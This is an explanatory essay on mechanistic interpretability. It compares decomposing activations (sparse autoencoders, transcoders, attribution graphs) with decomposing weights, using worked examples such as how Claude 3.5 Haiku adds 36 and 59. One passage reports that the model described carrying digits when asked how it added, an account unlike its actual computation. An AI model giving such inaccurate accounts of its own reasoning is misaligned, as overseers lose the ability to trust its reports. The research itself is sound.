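# Activations or parameters first: two strategies for mechanistic interpretability

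## Activations, weights and what it means to decompose a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled binary. Researchers can inspect every number inside the network, but no programmer wrote those numbers and none of them is labelled.

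Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure as a cycle: split the network into parts small enough to study, form a hypothesis about what each part does, test the hypothesis against the network's behaviour, and start again if it fails. Researchers disagree about how to split the network, which can be done through its activations or its parameters. *Activations* are the vectors of numbers the network computes at each layer for a particular input. *Parameters*, or *weights*, are the numbers that training fixed. They form the matrices that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's, and they stay the same whatever the input is.

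### One pass through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small one, with four layers and about 67 million weights. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,277 entries. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the start of the *residual stream*, a running sum that the model keeps for each token position. Each layer adds its output to the sum, and can remove something already there only by adding its negative. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the embedding plus the outputs of the layers so far.

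Each of the four layers consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between positions. It has six heads that run in parallel, each in a space of 128 dimensions. At every position i, a head multiplies the residual stream xᵢ by three matrices to get a query W_Q xᵢ, a key W_K xᵢ and a value W_V xᵢ. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j measures how relevant j is to i, and a softmax function turns these dot products into positive fractions Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then averages the values, weighted by these fractions, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

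Elhage and colleagues point out that this arithmetic has two separable parts. The QK circuit, built from W_Q and W_K, determines which tokens a head attends to. The OV circuit, built from W_O and W_V, determines what information the head moves from them. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt". The QK circuit matches the second "Aunt" to the first, so that the model attends to the word that followed, and the OV circuit copies "Sally" to the current position.

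The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix W_in to get 3,072 numbers, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each of these separately. It multiplies the result by W_out to get 768 numbers again and adds them to the stream. The 3,072 numbers in the middle are the layer's *neurons*. The nonlinear function (GELU in this model) leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

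Four matrices in each attention layer and two in each MLP layer make 24 matrices in all, with about 28 million weights between them. (The embedding accounts for the rest.) Each does the same elementary thing:

y = Wx

Here x and y are activations, which differ for every token of every text, while W is the same for all of them. The softmax and the GELU have no learned parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as holding information, and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing the result. Much of the field uses these terms. "Reading" means taking a dot product with an activation, and "writing" means adding a vector to one.

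### Neurons, heads and superposition

A model's architecture already divides it into parts, but those parts are not necessarily the right ones for a decomposition. The architecture singles out no directions in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, along with matching rotations of every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the 300th coordinate has no more significance than any other direction. The GELU does single out the neuron axes, because it acts on each neuron separately. Some neurons line up with a recognisable property of the text, but many are *polysemantic*, which means that they respond to several unrelated properties. Attention heads also look like natural units, because each adds its own output to the stream, but Bushnaq and colleagues find that computations in their model typically spread over several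 heads.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. It assumes that a network represents a *feature*, a property of the input such as "is written in French", as a direction in activation space. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer represents more features than that, some of the directions must overlap. A dot product used to read one feature will then also pick up a little of others, an effect called *interference*.

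The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Three feature directions of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so two dimensions can represent three features without loss when only one is active at a time. If all three are active at equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation is the same as when no feature is active, so no method can recover the features from it.

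So superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. In the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions kept only the two most important when the features were dense. When they were sparse, it also stored others along overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues give a classical lower bound on this overlap. For d unit-length directions in m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different directions sum to at least d(d − m)/m. The arrangement of three directions in a plane meets this bound exactly, with a sum of 1.5.

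The evidence for superposition in large language models is less direct, since nobody has a list of their true features to count. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it because, as Shi and colleagues note, two features can lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues that took the behaviour of early-layer neurons in trained models as evidence of superposition but did not try to show that features outnumber neurons. Most researchers on both sides of the dispute still assume that superposition is common and design their methods around it.

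### Decomposing an activation and decomposing a matrix

To decompose an activation x is to write it approximately as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed list, called a dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The dictionary can have many more directions than the activation space has dimensions, to allow for superposition. Nearly all the coefficients z must be zero on any one token, since the decomposition would be trivial without this sparsity. The directions d are then candidate features, and the few nonzero coefficients indicate which features are present and how strongly. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known tool of the activation-first strategy, learn such a dictionary from a large sample of activations.

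A weight matrix has no coefficients that vary from token to token, so its decomposition takes another form. The building block is a *rank-one matrix*, u vᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the product uᵢvⱼ. Multiplying an activation by it gives

(u vᵀ)x = u (v · x)

The piece only measures how much of the direction v is in the input and writes that much of the direction u to the output. Decomposing W means writing it as a sum of such pieces, W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … , and the hope is that each piece, or a small group of them, carries out one recognisable step of the model's computation. Rank-one pieces also take little storage. W_in in the four-layer model has about 2.4 million entries, while one piece of it takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to store. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) adopted rank-one pieces because an earlier method, which fitted full-sized matrices for every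 component, took a great deal of compute to run.

Superposition is also why a matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns. Take the 2 × 3 matrix whose columns are the three directions at 120 degrees. It maps three feature strengths to a point in a plane. If each column is one piece, an input with a single active feature uses only one of the three pieces. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, gives only two pieces. Their output directions are perpendicular, so at most one of the three columns can line up with either direction, and the remaining features need both pieces.

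### The identity matrix, split two ways

A smaller case brings out a difficulty that every method for decomposing weights has to meet. The 2 × 2 identity matrix I copies its input to its output. With e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), it has at least these two decompositions:

I = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ

I = ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

Both sums equal the matrix exactly. Suppose the matrix only ever receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). On (1, 0), the piece e₁e₁ᵀ produces the full output, (1, 0), and the piece e₂e₂ᵀ produces zero. In the second decomposition, the two pieces produce (½, ½) and (½, −½), which must be added to get (1, 0). If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, each would need only one piece of the second decomposition but both pieces of the first.

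| Input | Pieces needed in e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ | Pieces needed in ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | e₁e₁ᵀ | both |
| (0, 1) | e₂e₂ᵀ | both |
| (1, 1) | both | ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ |
| (1, −1) | both | ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ |

The matrix is the same in every row of the table, so which split needs the fewest pieces per input depends only on the inputs. The matrix could also be split along any other pair of perpendicular directions, which makes the number of possible splits infinite. Cao and colleagues make the general point that a weight matrix has many decompositions, and that the weights alone do not show which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses on its actual activations. A parameter-first researcher therefore needs data as well as weights, together with a preference for splits in which each input needs few pieces.

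### Ablation

To test whether a part of a model is needed, researchers *ablate* it, which means removing or shrinking it, running the model again and checking whether the output changes. In an activation, they set the coefficient of one dictionary direction to zero. In a matrix, they multiply one of its rank-one pieces by a number below one. On the input (1, 0), ablating e₂e₂ᵀ leaves the output unchanged, but ablating either piece of the other decomposition changes it.

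The effect of removing one part of a model depends on what else is removed with it. For example, the identity matrix can be written as the sum of I, u vᵀ and −u vᵀ, for any vectors u and v. Removing both u vᵀ and −u vᵀ does no harm, but removing only one corrupts the output for any input that has a component along v. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar case to argue for a strict test, under which an explanation may call parts unimportant only if every combination of them can be removed without harm.

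Effects also vary in size. Shi and colleagues review experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which removing a single neuron that detects French text raised the model's prediction error by 8% in a network with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can detect French reliably and still matter little to a large model, presumably because many other parts of the network carry the same information.

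### Which object to decompose first

Activations are ambiguous in much the same way as weights. Suppose a layer's activations distinguish red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. We can describe them with four features, one for each combination, or with two colours and two shapes. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that a sparse autoencoder trained at a single layer cannot tell which description matches the model, because later layers may not use the sparser one. The post distinguishes features of the activations, which capture statistical structure in the vectors, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use.

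Not all readers of the post were persuaded. One replied that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction and are therefore a very good place to start, even if the features found there need correcting later. Another agreed that the goal is ultimately to understand the weights, and thought it unclear whether activations are a useful stepping stone towards them. Hardly anyone proposes to ignore either activations or weights for good. The disagreement is mostly about which to decompose first, since researchers and computing power are limited, and building either a dictionary of features or a catalogue of weight components takes a lot of both.

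Work on activations started earlier. Sparse autoencoders for language models date from 2023, and transcoders and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, followed within two years. The current family of parameter decomposition methods began in 2025 and was first applied to a complete, though small, language model in April 2026.

The two strategies conflict on four points. Researchers dispute whether the parts each method finds are the ones the model computes with, or merely parts that reproduce its outputs. They also dispute whether either approach can cover models far larger than those on which it has worked best. Attention layers are a separate problem, because a full account has to explain what determines where a model attends as well as what information it moves. Finally, a safety auditor judging whether a particular model is dangerous may find one kind of explanation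 much more useful than the other.

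## The case for starting with activations

Researchers who start with activations want to see what is inside a model before committing to a theory of how it works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare their tools to the microscope, which let biologists see cells for the first time. They hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in a language model, much as cells are the building blocks of organisms. They warn against taking the analogy too literally, since the concept of a feature is still fuzzy.

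Researchers first find features, then work out how the features act on one another to produce an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do both. Anthropic published it on the same day in March 2025 as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and the two papers remain the best examples of the strategy.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with a single wide hidden layer. It receives an activation x and has to return the same activation. The encoder matrix W_enc computes one coefficient for each dictionary entry, a ReLU sets the negative coefficients to zero, and the decoder matrix W_dec, whose columns are the dictionary directions, adds the directions back together:

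z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vectors b_enc and b_dec are offsets, which the SAE also learns. In the basic version of the method, training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second grows with every active coefficient, and a larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate dictionary. The directions must keep a fixed length, because otherwise the network could drive the penalty toward zero by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening its directions to match.

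Suppose an SAE has found the three directions at 120 degrees, reads along each of them and needs no offsets. It recovers a single active feature of strength t exactly, as before. If the first two features are active together at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The reconstruction is half as long as it should be, and the squared error is ¼. The penalty introduces an error even when only one feature is active. The loss as a function of that feature's coefficient a is (t − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = t − λ/2, so the trained SAE will slightly underestimate the feature's strength, an effect researchers call *shrinkage*.

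An SAE shows which features are active at a layer but not how the model computed them. Ameisen and colleagues consider SAEs poorly suited to studying *circuits* (groups of features and the connections between them) because SAEs decompose representations rather than computations. A feature entering an MLP layer affects a feature leaving it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect depends on what else is active.

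A *transcoder* gets around this by changing the training target. It has the same architecture as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP layer's output y from the layer's input x, so the error term becomes ‖y − ŷ‖². Like a neuron, a transcoder feature reads one direction, applies a simple nonlinearity and writes another direction. But only a few features are active at once, and their meanings are usually easier to recognise than those of neurons. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, a feature in layer 3 acts directly on a feature in layer 7 through the dot product between the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads.

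### Features that write to many layers

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and E_ℓ the encoder matrix there, the feature activations are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ collects contributions from the features of all layers up to ℓ, each with its own decoder matrix D:

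ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The loss adds up the squared errors ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² over all layers and has a new penalty, a sum over all features i:

λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the list of everything feature i writes, at every layer, and c is a constant. Because tanh starts at zero and levels off at one, the penalty roughly counts the active features. Once a feature is clearly active, making it stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty, which reduces the pressure towards shrinkage.

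Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write to many layers because models write the same information at more than one layer. In many models the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so information from an early layer fades by comparison unless later layers write it again. Transcoders trained separately for each layer record every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. With a CLT, features in layer 1 accounted for the whole path. On an analogy prompt about capitals, using a CLT instead of per-layer transcoders shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

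This simplification may misrepresent how the model works. In the same example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works that way, the CLT has replaced its mechanism with a different one.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest CLT for the research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token (fewer than one in a hundred thousand), and an error of 21.7%.

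### The replacement model

Replacing the MLP outputs at every layer with the CLT's predictions gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original's attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on tokens that the original 18-layer model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the trivial ones. The replacement model's most likely token matched the original's in 50% of cases. That is remarkable for a network with all its MLP layers replaced, but too low for it to stand in for the original. Errors compound across layers because those in early layers alter the input to later ones.

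To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a *local replacement model*. They run the original model once on the prompt and record its attention fractions, the denominators it uses to rescale the residual stream before each layer, and the difference between each MLP's output and the CLT's prediction. The local replacement model keeps the fractions and denominators fixed and adds the differences back as constants.

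On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. This match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues liken the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. The advantage of their model is that it is linear apart from the features' thresholds, so the influence of one feature on another is a single well-defined number.

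### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows these influences for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the leading candidates for the next token, and *error nodes*, which represent what the CLT failed to predict. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

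where a_s is the activation of the source. The factor w(s→t) adds up every linear route from what the source writes to what the target reads. A route may run along the residual stream or pass through the OV circuits of attention heads.

In a made-up example, a source feature has an activation of 3, and two heads carry its output to the target's position. The first head attends to the source with a fraction of 0.4, and the dot product at the far end of its OV circuit is 2. For the second head, these values are 0.1 and −1. So w(s→t) = 0.4 · 2 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.7, and the edge has a weight of 3 · 0.7 = 2.1, which is the amount the source adds to the target's input. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input before the threshold. However, the attention fractions are taken as given, so the graph doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

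Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. In the resulting matrix A, the strength of a path is the product of its edges, and adding up paths of every length gives the influence of each node on each other node:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually leaves one node in ten and about one edge in five hundred.

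The same matrix can be used to measure how much of the computation a graph explains. Suppose the output gets 75% of its input from one feature, that feature gets 80% of its own input from a token in the prompt, and the rest in both cases comes from error nodes. Then 0.75 · 0.8 = 60% of the output traces back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *replacement score*. Their *completeness score* gives credit for every important node whose immediate inputs are known, even if those inputs can't be fully traced back to the prompt. On a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", the 10-million-feature CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Separate transcoders with the same total number of features had scores of 0.37 and 0.78.

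Pruning lowers both scores, because the nodes it removes count as errors. For a prompt in which the model has to complete the acronym "IASG", the trade-off was as follows:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

In the last step, researchers manually label each remaining feature from the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, and group features with similar roles into *supernodes*. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They form one supernode because all that matters for the acronym is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods was good enough.

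### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest published graph is for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with 95. Arithmetic allows an unusually thorough check of the feature labels. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems with operands from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. In these plots, a feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for final digits appears as a grid.

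The graph has several parallel paths. One handles final digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings ("_6 + _9"), which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths handle rough size, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to one for a sum near 92. The paths converge on features for a sum ending in 95, which promote the output.

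Ameisen and colleagues call features such as "_6 + _9" lookup-table features, and they have an argument for why the network needs them. The input to a feature at the "=" sign is a contribution from the first operand plus a contribution from the second. Writing f for this input,

f(1 + 4) + f(2 + 3) = f(1 + 3) + f(2 + 4)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 makes the left side positive, so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The network needs an intermediate step that responds to particular pairs, which is what the lookup-table features provide.

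To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself, setting one supernode at a time to the negative of its original value and observing the features downstream. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the path for final digits and left the path for size mostly intact. The model then confidently gave 98, which has the right tens digit and the final digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the rough-size features had the opposite effect and left the final-digit path unchanged. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the output was 91. The experiments are good evidence that the paths are separate, but much weaker evidence for any explanation of the exact digit the model outputs.

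Lindsey and colleagues then found the "_6 + _9" feature active in texts that contain no sums. One was a bibliography entry for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They also asked the model how it had worked out 36 + 59, and it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one, which is nothing like the method shown in the graph.

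Even for addition, the features were hard to label correctly. From the example texts alone, Ameisen and colleagues thought the "_6 + _9" feature detected sums ending in 5, and they found the mistake only when they looked at plots of all 10,000 problems. For most subjects, researchers can't list every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues wonder how much worse the mistakes must be with "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

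Two other cases in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* have become standard examples. For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. In the other case, Haiku continued a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.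 In the others, either the CLT has no feature for the planned word or the model did not plan.

### What the researchers could not explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even those accounts cover only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Some of the failures come from gaps in the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in deliberately scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. Such gaps are a problem because unusual inputs are often the ones investigators most want to understand.

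Another weakness is that graphs show only active features, although a feature's absence can also matter. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer. They are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a confident but false answer would omit them because they were suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin, which works if researchers already suspect which prompts to compare.

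Feature splitting is a different kind of problem because larger dictionaries make it worse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. The features also became more specific as the CLT grew. Researchers can compensate by grouping features into supernodes, but they do this by hand, one prompt at a time, which makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

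A graph also holds for only one prompt. The CLT has prompt-independent connections too, namely the dot products V between what one feature writes and what another reads, and in principle they could reveal the model's general algorithms. Many of them are meaningless, however. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can have a large dot product even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filtered these out by weighting each connection from feature i to feature j by how strongly the two are active together:

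V′ᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is an average over text. This made the connections of a feature for naming games much easier to understand. It does badly with inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will seldom be active at the same time. Their stated ideal is a set of units and connections that hold for every input, and they say that their work falls short of it.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict interventions. They ablated every feature on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influences in the graph. When they applied the same disturbance to Haiku's smaller 18-layer relative and to its local replacement model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but became less similar over further layers. They caution that if A activates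 B and B activates C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, because the intervention uses the same arithmetic as the edge. Only the effect on C, or on the output, is a real test. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change an output, which suggests that the features they had found were only part of the mechanism. Later work on whether CLTs learn the wrong circuits starts from these limitations.

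### The argument from what activations contain

The simplest argument for starting with activations is that they contain all the information the rest of the model uses. The residual stream at a given layer, taken across every position in the text, is the only input to the remaining layers.

This is true, but completeness alone is not a reason to use an SAE. The raw coordinates of the residual stream also contain everything, and without the reconstruction error that a dictionary always has. The case for dictionaries has to rest on people being able to understand them.

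The defenders' stronger argument is that features are useful even when the dictionary divides things differently from the model. A researcher can look up the texts that activate a feature, name the feature and recognise it in another graph. Suppose the dictionary has features for red squares and red circles, but later layers use only the colour. The combined effect of the two features is then the effect of red, at least if squares and circles are the only shapes. On this view, a dictionary at the wrong level of detail is inconvenient, but still far better than not knowing that the model represents colour at all.

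Critics reply that the main task of a decomposition is to find out which features later layers combine, and that a dictionary alone does not do this. This objection counts against an SAE trained at a single layer. It is weaker against a transcoder, which has to imitate part of the computation, and the Apollo Research post did not include transcoders among the methods it criticized.

### Exploration and repair

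Lindsey and colleagues argue mainly that starting with activations helps researchers discover mechanisms they had not thought of. A researcher who already has a hypothesis can often test it with simpler tools, such as a linear probe, a small classifier that detects one chosen property in the activations. They expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will usually be the hard part, and will get harder as models become more capable. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but researchers can then use it on any number of prompts. They report that when the method works, a practised researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. They did not record their guesses in advance or run a blinded comparison, so the claim that graphs reveal things nobody would have guessed is their own impression.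 The rhyme case makes that impression believable, because they had expected to find that the model improvised.

The tools also work on models that people use. By 2025, activation-first researchers had published case studies of a production model, while a year later parameter-first researchers had reached only a small four-layer model. The computing requirements are also manageable for outside researchers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia.

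Finally, defenders expect to be able to fix the faults. Ameisen and colleagues want to train dictionaries for attention layers, to let broad and narrow features coexist in one hierarchy, and to optimise directly for agreement with the model's mechanisms. Other groups have trained dictionaries to preserve the activations of later layers. All of these changes bring in more information about how the model computes. They are compatible with the activation-first strategy, which is a claim about where to begin, though a critic could call them a gradual concession to the parameter-first strategy. Lindsey and colleagues describe their method as a "stepping stone" and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term abstraction.

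A recent challenge to the dictionaries comes from the activations-first side. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many of the features were copies of single neurons, in that they read and write nearly the same directions as one neuron in the original MLP layer. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model, these copies make up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the late layers of the largest, they make up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of activations.

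Most of the features that recurred across training runs were also neuron copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. They also built replacement models directly from neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a small trained correction. These models matched the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders did better on narrow concepts. For a sample of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

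These results weaken the case for learning a dictionary more than the case for starting with activations, since neurons are activations too. They suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early, and that some of what a transcoder learns helps it reconstruct vectors but doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

### Who is pursuing it

Anthropic remains the centre of this work. Its researchers post preliminary results every month or so and ask readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting. In Anthropic's July 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah reworks the 2021 framework of QK and OV circuits in terms of features. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it can steer the model's behaviour. Critics say dictionaries lack this kind of downstream information. The June 2026 *Circuits Updates* introduce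 the turn-averaged SAE, another variety of sparse autoencoder.

Much of the other work is done publicly. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that participants in its fellows programme had built with Decode Research. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes and displays attribution graphs for open models, and lets users test a graph by setting features to chosen values. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data, hosts an interactive version. That August, Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) announced openly available CLTs, steering on Neuronpedia and graphs for Qwen3-4B. It also presented a joint survey by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in which researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind replicated and extended the original results.

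The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, which includes He and colleagues, has gone furthest in explaining the attention computations that graphs with frozen attention patterns leave out. Their "complete replacement models" add sparse, interpretable attention components to the transcoders, and Neuronpedia now generates attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B.

Google DeepMind has contributed mainly by publishing dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined its Gemma Scope transcoders, among others, and a successor, Gemma Scope 2, featured in the Neuronpedia release of January 2026. Researchers without the means to train a dictionary can use published ones to start with activations straight away, though publishing them does not commit a laboratory to the view that activations should come first.

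## The case for starting with parameters

Dictionaries describe the vectors a network computes. Researchers who prefer to start with parameters object that these vectors are only the inputs and outputs of the computation, while the weights and the fixed nonlinear functions carry it out. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a May 2026 post about the newest parameter-first method, calls activations the model's "thoughts" and says reading them does not immediately explain the computations behind them.

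A January 2025 Apollo Research post that distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model gives a detailed version of this objection. Its argument relies on four examples, and readers replied to each in the comments.

### Four ways a dictionary can mislead

A network might receive two numbers, x and y, and compute some function of them. In the data, every pair (x, y) happens to lie on one complicated curve, but the network never learned to use this. The curve is still present in the activations, so a dictionary will have features for it. Real data contain far more such regularities than a finite model can use. The Apollo researchers conclude that fully understanding a model's activations may be harder than understanding what the model does.

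The usual reply is that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes. One reader thought this was more or less sufficient. The response was that nobody knows what the correct output would be after such a change, and that a direction only close to the one the model uses might also pass the test. Another reader pointed to dictionaries trained to account for each feature's effect on the output. An Apollo researcher doubted that these solve all such problems. He also thought that anyone who needs them has conceded that activations alone are not enough, because these dictionaries also use information about the model's computation.

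The example is also a problem for transcoders. Suppose an MLP layer only rotates the plane containing the curve. A transcoder could still cut the curve into segments and use a separate feature to map each segment to its rotated copy. When a reader raised this case, the Apollo researchers agreed that ordinary transcoders have similar problems, but they considered transcoders a step in the right direction.

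A dictionary can also capture something the model uses but divide it in the wrong places. For example, an SAE with 500 entries might split a curve in a ten-dimensional activation space into 500 short segments. The model's later layers might read only 100 directions, which follow most of the curve coarsely and a few crucial stretches very finely. The two sets of directions would then have little in common. The Apollo researchers say that an SAE trained at the start of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, finds a family of features like this for a token's position in the text.

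For the red and blue squares and circles, a dictionary with one entry per combination needs one active feature for each object, while a dictionary with separate entries for colours and shapes needs two. Training an SAE with four entries will favour the combinations because they are sparser.

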